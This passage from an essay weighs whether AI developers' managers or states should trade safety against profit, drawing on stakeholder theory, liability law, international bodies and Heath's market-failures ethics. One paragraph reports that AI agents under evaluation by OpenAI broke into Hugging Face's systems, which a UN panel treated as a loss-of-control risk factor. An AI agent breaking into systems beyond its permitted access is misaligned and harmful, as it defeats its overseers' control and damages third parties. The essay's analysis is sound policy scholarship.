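Unlike the old state railways, a private company with duties to stakeholders could still go bankrupt, and its share price would still fall if it wasted money. The French and Canadian experience is therefore better evidence of what happens when owners give vague instructions than of what a private AI developer would do with a duty to the public. Nora's proposal is perhaps the most useful part of that experience. He would have let companies keep their social goals but had somebody outside the company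 decide what each goal required and what it was worth.

### Whether one objective is any easier

Two management scholars, Anant Sundaram and Andrew Inkpen, had argued, much as Jensen did, that having more than one objective makes a company difficult or even impossible to govern. Freeman and colleagues replied that a company is difficult to govern when it has only one. Nobody can work out how hiring a personnel director in Omaha will affect Friday's share price, so a manager who tries to base decisions on the share price has little to guide them. They added John Stuart Mill's point that people who want to maximize something may do better if they don't consciously aim at it.

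These are good reasons for a manager not to spend her day thinking about the share price. Jensen accepted a similar point, that no company could maximize its long-run value while mistreating its customers or staff. But a board has to judge the manager as well as advise her, and it may still judge her by the share price even if it advises her not to focus on it.

Freeman and colleagues also thought critics exaggerate the conflict between stakeholders. Any company, whatever theory it follows, has to offer terms that persuade suppliers, workers and customers to deal with it. Over time their interests have to align, because a group that does badly will leave. Managers must therefore settle conflicts well enough that no group leaves or, worse, uses "the political process" to take value for itself or regulate everyone else.

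For a supplier this is a real form of accountability, and it needs no formula. A supplier who dislikes the terms can sell to someone else, and a manager who loses enough suppliers will notice. The farmer in Malawi has no such option, because canceling a contract with the developer would not remove the danger. He can only turn to politics, which Freeman and colleagues treat as something for managers to head off. They offer "the folly of regulation" as one reason for managers to create value for stakeholders. Yet by their own account of how stakeholders protect themselves, people facing risks that reach everyone have to rely on the state.

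As evidence that companies can manage several objectives, defenders of stakeholder theory name Johnson & Johnson, Merck, 3M and Motorola, among others, as firms that answered the question of whose values count and prospered for a long time. They list these successes without counting the companies that tried the same thing and failed. In a response to Freeman and colleagues, Sundaram and Inkpen complained that stakeholder theorists criticize the shareholder view without offering an alternative that anyone could support with data. Others have since collected data on what managers do when they are allowed, or have promised, to consider everyone.

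### What managers did with permission to consider everyone

During the wave of hostile takeovers in the late twentieth century, many American states passed constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers and others, as well as shareholders, when deciding whether to sell the company. Labor unions supported the laws because they feared layoffs. Even Freeman and colleagues remarked that some of these laws were obvious excuses for managers to look after themselves.

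Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined what directors did with this power. They collected the terms of 105 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, in 18 states with constituency statutes. They chose private equity because such buyers have strong incentives to cut costs, which puts workers at risk. In 95% of the sales, the company's leaders negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire people. In the rest, employees had no power to enforce the limit. Customers, suppliers, creditors and the environment generally got nothing either. Shareholders received well above the market price for their shares, and the leaders often secured extra payments or a job with the new owner.

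The researchers considered other explanations, including uncertainty about what the statutes allowed and the need for shareholders to approve the sale, but found incentives the most plausible. Executives own shares, and protecting workers costs the buyer money, which can lower the price those shares fetch. Still, a sale is an unusually hard test, because shareholders stand to gain more than at almost any other time and executives who are about to leave have little reason to care whether the staff still trust them. The same executives might have treated workers better in an ordinary year.

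In these sales, managers served shareholders well and also benefited themselves, but they almost never used their discretion to help anyone else. The law had given other groups no way to make them use it. This was not quite the outcome Jensen had feared, which was that managers with vague duties would escape shareholders' control.

Promises to serve stakeholders had little more effect than permission to do so. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a statement in which 181 of them committed to deliver value to all stakeholders. *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita 2022) covers more than 600 documents from 128 public companies that had joined the statement. Two years after the statement, most of the companies still had governance guidelines that put shareholders first. Shareholders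 at 26 of them had submitted proposals about carrying out the statement, and none of those companies accepted that it required any change. No company used a measure of stakeholders' welfare to set its directors' pay.

Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the statement was mostly for show. The Business Roundtable disagrees. Corporate documents are indirect evidence of how companies behave, because a company can raise wages without amending its bylaws, but they are better evidence of whether companies can be held to account. An employee who thought a signatory had broken its promise would have found almost nothing in these documents to hold the company to.

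*Stakeholder Value* (Flugum and Souther, 2023) comes closer to testing Jensen's fear. It covers 24,572 quarterly earnings reports by American companies from 2015 to 2020, along with what managers said in public over the following two weeks. Managers whose earnings had fallen short of analysts' forecasts were 36% to 38% more likely to talk about serving stakeholders. The increase was small in absolute terms, roughly two more cases per hundred reports, because such talk followed only about 5.6% of reports on average.

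The details look like excuse-making, though. The effect was strongest when earnings had narrowly missed the forecast, and it nearly vanished among the third of companies with the worst misses, where investors would be more likely to check the explanation. Companies that had used the language before tended to drop it after a good quarter. The disappointing companies also had lower average ESG scores, which rate a company's environmental, social and governance record, so they had not spent their profits on good works.

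The excuse may also have helped chief executives keep their jobs. Those who talked about stakeholders were less likely to be replaced after poor results, even though investors reacted no differently to the earnings. Flugum and Souther could not observe anyone's motives, and a board might keep a chief executive for reasons that also lead him to talk this way. Even so, their results are close to what Jensen would have predicted.

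### Safety as a floor

These difficulties are worst when managers may trade one goal against another. A board could instead set a floor, or side constraint, telling the manager to earn as much as she can from plans that score at least 70 for safety. This rules out Plan A, and she should choose B over C because B earns more. Nobody has to put a price on a point of safety, and no amount of profit can make up for a failing score. Afterward the board needs to check only whether her plan met the floor and whether any plan that earned more would have met it too.

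However, someone has to set the floor. At 60 the winner is A, and at 85 it is C. A manager who can choose the floor after she has chosen the plan can defend any of the three, just as she could by choosing the value of a safety point. Whoever sets the floor at 85 has also decided that the ten points between B and C are worth giving up $3 billion, even though the instructions don't state that tradeoff. A floor also gives the manager no reason to exceed it. If she could raise earnings slightly by letting plan B's score fall from 80 to 70, her instructions would require her to do it.

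Somebody other than the manager can set a floor in advance, and whether the manager has met it is a yes or no question. Research on executive pay suggests that this matters. Many companies now tie part of their executives' bonuses to ESG goals. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, found that executives missed all their financial targets 22% of the time, while only 6 of the 247 companies that disclosed an ESG incentive reported that executives had missed all their ESG targets. Meeting the ESG targets was not associated with better ESG scores, so the most likely explanation is that the targets were easy or the judges were lenient.

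Some of the targets gave boards wide discretion to decide whether executives had met them. *ESG Overperformance?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024), a summary of the same research, describes how Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, earned part of a bonus for carrying out layoffs with "a focus on dignity and respect". A board would be very unlikely to find that he had missed such a target. Other companies used targets that left no such discretion, such as the number of safety incidents reported to regulators, and executives missed these more often.

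Clear targets also ease the multitask problem. *How ESG Pay Metrics Change CEO Incentives* (Agarwal, Gómez and colleagues, 2025) examines pay at 735 American companies from 2008 to 2023. It measures how much an executive gains when the share price rises by 1%. When a company added ESG goals, the part of that gain tied to financial targets fell by about 20%, or $4,600 from an average of $23,500. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts this, because a board that wants an executive to work on a vague goal has to weaken the incentive to pursue a precise one. But the reduction almost disappeared when the new goal was also precise, such as a definite cut in carbon emissions. A company that can measure safety well may not have to choose between rewarding safety and rewarding profit.

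Safety from catastrophe is much harder to measure than safety from ordinary accidents. A chemical plant's managers can count injuries each year and see whether they are falling. An AI developer that ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every year would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and its record would look perfect until one happened. Its board would have to rely on tests and estimates made beforehand, many of which may come from the company's own staff. A floor for AI therefore needs independent measurement even more than a floor for factory accidents does.

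Legislatures have the same problem as companies. They pursue growth, public health, national defense and dozens of other goals, but have never written down a formula that combines them, so voters can't compute an overall score. If the lack of a formula disqualified managers from weighing people's interests, it would disqualify legislators too. The case for leaving the weighing to the state has to rest on other differences, such as who chose the decision-makers and who can remove them.

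## Why states are thought better placed to weigh everyone's interests

Voters can remove a legislator whose priorities they dislike without needing a formula for weighing interests. A company's managers answer to a board that only shareholders elect. This difference is the oldest reason for giving the state, rather than managers, authority over decisions that affect everyone.

### Who chose the decision-maker

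In a democracy, the legislature approves taxes, officials spend the money, and courts settle disputes about what the law allows. Friedman complained that an executive who spends company money on a social goal does all three jobs at once, guided only by vague exhortations. If executives are to act as civil servants, he concluded, "they must be selected through a political process".

Heath also appeals to democratic deliberation, which suits the disagreement over AI. A cancer patient and a healthy thirty-year-old want different things from a risky model, and neither is making a mistake that an expert could correct. In a democracy, both can argue their case in public, and whoever loses can try to change the law later.

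Friedman's objection applies less well to a developer that holds a model back. He was defending owners whose money executives spend without permission, and he accepted that people may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital. Investors who buy shares in a company with a declared public mission have little reason to complain when it gives up some profit for that mission. Outsiders, however, never agreed to bear the risk of the model's release. Raising everyone's chance of death without asking them is more like taxation without representation than a charitable donation is. So the principle against such taxation counts at least as strongly against releasing a dangerous model as against withholding a profitable one.

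He also considered the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for slow political processes. He thought people who say this had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and wanted to get their way undemocratically. That is a fair answer to an executive who overrides a vote, but it is weaker when there has been no vote, because a legislature that has not yet considered a new danger hasn't rejected any proposal for dealing with it.

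### Rules that bind every competitor

A manager who delays a model for testing may lose customers to a rival. For example, suppose two developers share a market worth $10 billion, and testing costs a developer $1 billion. If only one tests, the other gets to market early and takes $8 billion of the sales. Each untested model also costs each company an expected $1 billion, because an accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry. The table shows what one company earns.

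| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | $4bn | $0 |
| Company skips testing | $7bn | $3bn |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns $3 billion more by skipping the tests. The rival faces the same figures, so both skip the tests and earn $3 billion each, although they would have earned $4 billion each if both had tested. A law that requires testing gets them the better result. Neither could get that result by deciding on its own to test, and a private agreement would be hard to enforce. The figures also leave out everyone else an accident might hurt, and counting their interests strengthens the case for the law.

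Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds similar pressures in frontier AI. Developers are racing for market share, and an accident like the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the reputations of careful companies as well as careless ones. Safety research is expensive, and rivals can use much of what one company learns, so each company has a reason to let the others pay for it.

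But a state's laws bind only the companies within its jurisdiction. If a third developer works in a country that requires no tests, it can take the early sales from the other two. Their government then faces the same choice the manager did, whether to be careful when that means losing business to somebody less careful.

### What lawsuits can and cannot do

Even without safety rules from the state, courts could give developers a reason to take care by making them pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1983) identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation in advance: whether the injurer could pay in full, whether it would face a lawsuit at all, whether officials or private parties know more about the danger, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits the typical accident,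 but that serious hazards to health or the environment call for regulation.

The cap on investors' losses that made firm value a poor measure of catastrophe also weakens lawsuits as a deterrent. Let *x* be what a developer spends on precautions, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society does best if the developer minimizes *x + p(x)h*. But a company with assets *y* smaller than *h* can lose only *y*, so it will minimize *x + p(x)y* and usually spend too little.

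A precaution that costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1% to 0.5% prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so the precaution would save it only $0.5 billion in expected damages. If lawsuits were its only worry, the developer would not buy the precaution.

Lawyers call a company that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. Trout asked which developers could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, while Anthropic and OpenAI would depend on whether investors would put in more money. These assessments use finances from mid-2025 and are probably too pessimistic about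 the fast-growing companies. Trout also thinks that competition for market share and overconfidence distort developers' decisions more than the inability to pay does.

However, the $20 billion limit applies only to insurance. The $1 trillion accident would cause fifty times that amount in harm, and no developer could be relied on to pay for it. According to Trout, existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

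A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may become less careful. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that such a company may "gamble for resurrection". Further damages can hardly leave it worse off, while one big success might save it. A company trying to build superhuman AI could gamble by going faster.

Another reason to favor regulation is that a company might escape a lawsuit. No one could sue over an engineered disease that killed everyone, and the victims of a less deadly one would have to find out who made it, whether an AI model helped, and which company's model it was.

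Lawsuits cost less to run than regulation, because courts have nothing to do until an accident happens, whereas inspectors need salaries every year. That saving could be decisive for a rare and minor harm, but it matters much less for a catastrophe. A regulator with a $500 million budget would be cheap if it got the developer to buy the $1 billion precaution, which prevents $5 billion of expected harm.

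Ramakrishnan accepts that frontier developers know far more than regulators or courts, which seems to be a reason to let them choose their own precautions and pay through lawsuits if those fail. But Ramakrishnan argues that liability also gives developers a reason to stop learning, because investigating a danger creates evidence that victims can later use against them. Society relies on these companies to discover what their models might do, so a legal system that discourages them from looking is partly self-defeating.

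Most of Ramakrishnan's article defends negligence law as a way to govern AI. It also considers reforms, such as extra damages for developers that fail to look for risks and personal liability for their directors. But Ramakrishnan doubts that these would be enough without laws that require developers to investigate their models and give independent parties the power to check that they have done so properly.

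Other proposals try to repair liability by changing who pays or when. A 2025 proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not afford, which would give each a reason to worry about the others' safety. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium for disasters too large for commercial insurers. In the example above, a premium equal to the expected harm would be 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which the developer could pay even though it could never pay the full trillion. Spending $1 billion on the precaution would cut that premium by $5 billion.

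Both proposals improve on ordinary lawsuits, but both still require public decisions. A legislature has to adopt them, and the official who sets the premium has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and put a value on the lives it would end.

### Corrections made elsewhere

Lawsuits protect poorly against catastrophe partly because they come after the harm. Timing is also a problem for the philosophical argument that companies may concentrate on business while the state looks after justice. The argument comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that justice mainly concerns a society's basic structure, meaning its main political, legal and economic institutions.

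The later philosophers Thomas Nagel and Samuel Scheffler examined the "division of moral labor" that this implies. *Navigating Our Way Between Market and State* (Smith, 2018) applies their reading to companies and gives the reasons for it. One person's efforts achieve little while institutions keep producing the same injustices, and a duty to remedy every injustice would overwhelm anyone who tried to meet it. Individuals still have to support just institutions, for instance by voting and paying taxes. Judges, legislators and regulators must also administer justice, and the public can hold them to account for how they do it.

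A baker in such a society can bargain over wages and the price of flour without working out whether the results leave anyone in town too poor, because the tax system and the public schools deal with that problem. Heath draws on the same idea when he assigns efficiency to markets and justice to the state. The two goals can conflict, and Smith explains that assigning them to different institutions is one way to compromise between them.

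But the baker's freedom is conditional. Rawls wrote that people and associations may pursue their own ends if they can be confident that elsewhere in society "the necessary corrections to preserve background justice are being made". If nobody is making those corrections, the baker can no longer justify her indifference by saying that dealing with poverty is somebody else's job. Smith notes that this freedom depends on working institutions and people who comply with them, and reports Abraham Singer's view that when the state fails, some of its duties pass to companies.

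Rawls was writing chiefly about rights, opportunities and income, where a late correction can still do some good. If AI makes a few shareholders enormously rich, a government can tax them next year, but it can't bring back people whom a model has helped to kill. So a developer, unlike the baker, can rely on the division of labor only if the state has already acted. A general expectation that the state will regulate when problems appear isn't enough.

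Smith proposes a less rigid division. States make markets possible by creating property rights, enforcing contracts and chartering companies, and in doing so they delegate some public choices to private firms. A drug company that decides which diseases to study is making a kind of health policy, with the state's permission. On this view, a legislature could deliberately leave some of the weighing of interests to AI developers. But a legislature that delegates a decision knows what it is handing over and can take it back. If it has not yet addressed a new technology, developers hold the power to decide without anyone having entrusted them with it.

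### Whom a state answers to

The division of labor assigns the corrections to public institutions without specifying which ones. National governments are the obvious candidates because they have courts, inspectors and police. But managers were judged unsuited to weighing everyone's interests partly because they answer to shareholders and not to everyone, and a similar objection applies to national governments. They answer only to their own citizens, and the US Congress, for example, answers to about 4% of the world's population.

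Suppose a new model would be worth $500 to each American and $20 to each person elsewhere, and that each person in the world would pay $100 to avoid the danger it brings. Americans would gain a net $400 each, or about $136 billion in total, while everyone else would lose $80 each, or more than $600 billion in total. Congress could approve the model after an honest and well-informed debate even though it would leave most of humanity worse off.

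A government's bias toward its own citizens is smaller when it is deciding only how much protection to buy, because protecting them from a global catastrophe protects people in other countries too. But it will probably still buy too little. If a safety rule would prevent 1,000 expected deaths worldwide, about 40 of them would be American, and a US government that counted only those 40 would reject many rules that were well worth their cost.

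People who have not been born have no vote anywhere. Even a world parliament elected by every living adult would include foreigners but not people born later.

The premise that counts against the company deciding therefore seems to count against the national state as well, and to favor an international body. Applied strictly, it would rule out that body too, since nobody can consult the unborn. A premise that rules out every possible decision-maker is no help in choosing one. It is more useful for comparing them. By this standard, a body has a better claim to decide if it answers to more of the people affected. A body with a good claim also needs some power to act on it.

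### What international bodies could do in 2026

The United Nations comes closest to including everyone. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, with 40 experts from all regions. On July 1, 2026, the panel released a preliminary report to give governments "a shared evidence base", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

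The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva the following week. The UN planned it as two days of talks among governments, technology companies, academics and civil society, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported on the incident that September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The panel said that a local failure could spread across national borders, though it did not predict a severe loss of human control. It suggested that AI safety may now concern countries' "collective security" and not only how companies run themselves.

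Neither the panel nor the Geneva talks can order a company to do anything. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. An expert body that fails to balance these demands loses its authority, which is the only power it has.

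International law can bind states, but it has so far done little about catastrophic AI risk. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, leaves out national defense, and lets each country choose how to apply it to private companies. The UN Security Council can issue orders that bind every member state, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can each veto them.

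Cooperation also depends on what governments can do at home. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI at the end of August 2026. Most had made fair progress in setting up institutions, but they were weaker at testing models, verifying what companies told them and holding anyone accountable. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and there were clear gaps in sharing information about risks across borders. The assessment, whose contributors included Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, relies on public information, so it may miss confidential arrangements.

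The UN also represents humanity less evenly than its membership suggests. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many of the governments that vote there never won a free election, so their delegates would fail Friedman's test of political selection, just as executives do.

### What states want and what they know

Governments are not neutral judges of AI, even toward their own citizens. A successful developer pays taxes and attracts investment, and its models may help the army and the intelligence services. A government that expects to use a model against its rivals has a reason to discount warnings about it, much like an executive who owns shares in the company. The World Internet Conference left military AI out of its assessment, so its figures don't cover the area where governments probably have the strongest reason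 to discount warnings.

Friedman asked how an executive, whose expertise is running a company, could know what would reduce inflation. With AI, the same question is harder for officials to answer than for executives. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, said in a panel press release quoted by Xinhua that AI is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

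Outside experts can help, but they are often less independent than they look. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the organizations that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Some of these founders probably still own shares in their old employers. Testers also need the developers' permission to examine the models, which gives them a reason not to offend the developers. A legislature could give testers a legal right of access, but it would have more trouble finding enough people who understand the models and have never worked for the companies that make them.

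Companies can also seek income through political favors instead of by making something people want, which economists call rent-seeking. Heath treats it as one more market failure that managers should not exploit. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* argues that rent-seeking that harms society is a government failure, because the fault lies in how the state uses its power.

The label matters when we decide how much power to give the state. If a large developer persuades the legislature to require a $50 million license that keeps small rivals out and does nothing for safety, the cause is the state's power to grant privileges, not anything about the market. Each new power over AI gives the state more privileges to grant.

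But a rule that large companies favor is not always a case of capture. In the two-company example, a testing law raised both developers' profits and made the public safer. A rule serves the public if it reduces the danger at a reasonable cost, and a company's support for the rule is weak evidence either way.

### Why an imperfect public process may still have the better claim

These are serious faults, but private companies share most of them. Managers profit from the AI race more directly than legislators do. They don't answer to foreigners or future generations either, and they can keep unwelcome test results to themselves. Their clear advantage over the state is knowledge, but knowing more does not give someone the right to decide. Patients, for example, decide whether to have an operation even though the surgeon understands it far better.

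The public process also lets outsiders challenge a decision. In a working democracy, a court can strike down a regulator's decision, journalists can demand documents, and an opposition party can campaign to reverse the policy. Smith quotes the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote after the financial crisis that "politics, not capitalism, is responsible for promoting the public good". Habermas thought that law should stay open to moral criticism from citizens, whereas companies act within a market that rewards profit. This argument for state regulation is much weaker when citizens cannot criticize or remove their government, which may enforce rules very well but can't claim that the people living under them had a say.

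Foreigners have no vote in the country where a developer works, which matters more when its government permits a danger than when it prevents one. A government can stop a company on its own territory from endangering the world without permission from anyone abroad. A farmer in Malawi benefits from this even if no American legislator has ever thought about him. However, Congress cannot consent to a danger on his behalf. If it licenses a model that puts him at risk, the license may settle the matter between the developer and the American public, but it doesn't answer his complaint.

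A national ban can also hurt foreigners. If the banned model would have sped up cancer research, patients in Malawi lose a possible cure through a decision they had no part in. Still, most people think exposing someone to a new danger needs more justification than withholding a benefit. If they are right, a national government has a fairly good claim to refuse a risk on everyone's behalf and a much weaker claim to accept one.

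## What managers still owe when the state does the weighing

Even a government with a good claim to refuse a risk on everyone's behalf cannot write a rule for each decision a developer makes, so some dangerous steps will stay legal and profitable. Heath addresses such steps in his market failures approach, which he set out in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) and revised in *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023). He asks what purpose society has in letting companies seek profit, and he wants managers to turn down any profit that defeats that purpose.

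### Why society lets companies seek profit

A gas station owner who cuts her prices hopes to take customers from the station across the street. The golden rule seems to forbid this, since she would hate it if her neighbor did the same to her. Heath uses this example to show how badly everyday morality fits markets. As Mejia and Mass (2024) explain in *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists*, in the later book he compares business to war, where people also do things they would normally condemn. Philosophers of war ask when a country may fight and how its soldiers must behave once it does. Heath similarly asks whether a society should have markets and how people should behave in them.

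Heath defends markets because he thinks competition between sellers serves the public better than cooperation between them would. If two gas stations agreed on a high price, both would earn more at drivers' expense, so the law makes them compete. Rauterberg notes that managers who fix prices with a competitor can go to prison, although people praise cooperation in most of life. Heath calls the market a "staged competition" because society deliberately sets it up for what it produces.

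The economic basis for this is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which proves that a perfectly competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome. The theorem assumes, among other things, that buyers and sellers have full information, that none of them can set prices alone, that trading costs nothing, and that outsiders suffer no uncompensated harm, such as factory smoke. If one of these conditions fails, a company may make money without benefiting society.

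Heath also has to explain why people who do badly in markets should put up with them. According to Pouryousefi's (2023) review of *Ethics for Capitalists*, Heath argues that people can reasonably accept a good deal of inequality in return for the greater wealth that competition creates. That bargain gives businesspeople a "selective exemption" from everyday morality. Pouryousefi doubts that people agree on its terms as widely as Heath assumes. But a bargain of this kind could hardly extend to mortal danger. Although drivers have a reason to accept competition in which one gas station ruins another, nobody has a reason to accept competition that may kill bystanders.

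### What competitors may and may not do

Heath sorts ways of making money by whether they would work in a perfectly competitive market. As Moriarty (2019) explains in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, the "preferred" strategies, by which Heath means the morally permissible ones, are to make a new product, improve an old one or charge less. "Nonpreferred" strategies include polluting and selling goods with hidden defects. A developer uses a preferred strategy when it wins customers because its model writes better code, and a nonpreferred one when it wins them by skipping safety tests while strangers bear the danger.

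Many laws, such as pollution limits and bans on fraud, are meant to stop nonpreferred strategies. Heath thinks the law cannot stop them all because it is "a somewhat blunt instrument". Legislators often lack the information to write a good rule, and inspectors and courts cost money. If a ban would prevent $10 million of harm a year but cost $30 million a year to enforce, a sensible legislature will not pass it. Moriarty suggests that a legislature might have no workable way to forbid marketing to children.

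A legislature leaves such conduct legal because enforcing a ban would cost too much, not because it approves. A manager can stop the conduct at her own company for much less. Heath's rule for managers is that the ethical firm "does not seek to profit from market failures", even when the law would let it.

Heath compares this rule to sportsmanship. A football player about to kick the winning field goal need not ask how he would feel if the other team did it to him, but he still should not cheat or use a gap in the rulebook in a way that spoils the game. For companies, the rule includes not gaming regulations and not lobbying against those that correct market failures. The restriction on lobbying is especially relevant to who should weigh interests, because a manager cannot fairly say that the state should decide how much danger the public must accept while her company pays lobbyists to keep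 the state from deciding. She may still point out that a proposed rule would not make anyone safer.

In the 2014 book, managers' duties include minimizing negative externalities, reducing the gap between what the company knows and what its customers know, and not putting up barriers to new competitors or seeking tariffs. By 2023 Heath had reduced the list to four obligations. In Mejia and Mass's summary, companies should show restraint when they have market power, avoid creating or exploiting gaps in information, avoid making contracts more costly, and refrain from producing negative externalities, "or at least minimize" them. The difference between refraining and minimizing matters a great deal for a company whose product could kill millions of people.

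### Competitive pressure as an excuse

Heath admits that his rules are extremely demanding. He expects that a company would soon go out of business if it were the only one to obey them, and that competition will keep any corporation from obeying all of them in the near future. Rauterberg gives ExxonMobil as an example. If its managers decided to stop profiting from climate change, the company would have to pay for the damage done by burning its products, which the Stern review put at $85 per ton of carbon dioxide. That comes to more than $35 per barrel of oil. ExxonMobil's share price would plummet, and new owners could buy the company cheaply, fire the managers and reverse the policy.

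Heath answers that such pressure may excuse a manager but does not release her from the duty. Moriarty quotes him as writing that if all her competitors exploit a loophole, "this does not make it right to do so", though it may give her "a reasonable excuse for acting wrongly". Similarly, a bank teller who hands over customers' money at gunpoint still owes those customers protection, and they can still complain of their loss, but no reasonable person would blame the teller.

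The strength of an excuse depends on what the person stood to lose and what harm she did. A small grocer who copies his rivals' misleading packaging to stay open has a fairly good excuse, because his customers lose only a few cents each. A manager at an AI developer who risks millions of lives to protect market share has a very poor one. English law does not accept duress as a defense to murder even from someone whose own life was threatened, and a manager who holds back a model risks only her job and her investors' money.

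An excuse also applies only after a manager has acted. It affects how harshly others should judge her, but it gives her no reason to act that way. If she can foresee needing one, she should look for a way to avoid the wrong. Heath suggests that managers who deal with each other repeatedly may come to trust one another enough to agree on restraint. Rauterberg thinks such agreements would be as unstable as price-fixing cartels, because each member gains by breaking them and newcomers have not agreed to them.

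### A profitable step that might kill 82 million people

So far Heath's rule has seemed easy to follow, though expensive. Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion can gain $20 billion by releasing a model without a safeguard that no law requires. Leaving it out creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would kill 82 million people, about 1% of humanity, and bankrupt the company.

The shareholders' expected loss is $500 billion divided by 10,000, or $50 million, so the step is an excellent bet for them. Other people face an expected loss of 8,200 lives. If a life is valued at $1 million, the expected harm is $8.2 billion, and the step creates more value than it destroys. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $82 billion, far more than the value the step creates. The break-even point is about $2.4 million a life.

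These figures use the company's profit as the measure of society's gain, but the two are seldom equal. Some of the $20 billion may be profit taken from competitors, and customers may gain more from the model than they pay for it. The table shows how the result changes.

| Society's gain from the step | Break-even value of a life | Result at $1m a life | Result at $10m a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn (half the profit comes from rivals) | $1.2m | passes | fails |
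| $20bn (profit equals society's gain) | $2.4m | passes | fails |
| $100bn (customers gain another $80bn) | $12.2m | passes | passes |

A manager who valued each life at $1 million would not obviously be cheating. American regulators have commonly used figures of around $10 million or more, but economists derive such figures from what people will pay to reduce small risks, and poor people can pay less. Because the victims of this catastrophe could live anywhere, the manager has to decide whether the life of a farmer in Malawi counts for less than the life of an accountant in Ohio. Choosing a figure therefore requires the stakeholder balancing that, under the public-regulation argument, managers should not do.

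The externality exists whatever value she puts on a life, but that value determines whether creating it is inefficient. She also has to trust the estimate of 1 in 10,000. The step would pass if the true chance were below about 1 in 41,000 at $10 million a life, or below about 1 in 4,100 at $1 million. No developer can measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely.

Heath's account of managers' loyalty makes the value assigned to a life even more important. He holds that what shareholders are merely permitted to do becomes obligatory for managers once shareholders delegate it to them. So if shareholders have told a manager to pursue every legitimate profit, his theory leaves hardly any middle ground between what she must do and what she must not. She must leave the safeguard out if a life is valued at $1 million, but include it if a life is valued at $10 million.

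### Why the company cannot simply pay for the risk

Heath writes that if companies bore all the costs of what they make and charged customers accordingly, nobody could ask for further "social responsibility" toward the environment. Paul Forrester develops a similar thought in *The Generalized Market Failures Approach*, which extends the duty to avoid benefiting from market failures beyond managers to consumers, investors and workers. A person can meet this duty either by staying out of the transaction or by compensating whoever it harms.

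The company cannot compensate people after a catastrophe has killed them, but it could in principle pay everyone beforehand. Its step adds 1 in 1,000,000 to the average person's chance of dying, roughly the risk of driving a few hundred miles. Dividing $20 billion among 8.2 billion people would give each about $2.40, which is enough for someone who would accept that risk for $1 but not for someone who wanted $10. The company would have to find out how much each person wanted, and about a quarter of the people it asked would be children too young to consent.

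Without compensation, the step makes some people worse off, so it cannot be a Pareto improvement, however large the total gain. Heath presents Pareto efficiency as the moral core of his theory, though he writes that he has to hedge and qualify it. As Moriarty points out, almost every real change in policy makes somebody worse off and so would fail a strict Pareto standard. Moriarty thinks that in practice Heath has in mind something closer to Kaldor–Hicks efficiency, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do.

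The looser standard, Kaldor–Hicks efficiency, makes the theory usable but is much less reassuring for people who bear a risk without sharing in the gains. Their objections count only for as much as the official value of their lives, whereas under strict Pareto efficiency any one of them who received nothing could object.

### A public price or a stricter rule

A government could publish the dollar value to place on a life instead of leaving the choice to managers. At $10 million a life, the step would have a net loss of about $62 billion, so the manager would have to turn it down. She would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

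Even without a law on AI, she could borrow the figure that her government uses for road safety or air pollution. That would stop her from choosing a number to suit her bonus. These figures have limits, since agencies mostly develop them for small risks to their own citizens. A disaster that killed 82 million people at once would also wreck hospitals, governments and food supplies, so it would probably do more harm than 82 million separate road deaths. She would do better to treat the figure as a minimum.

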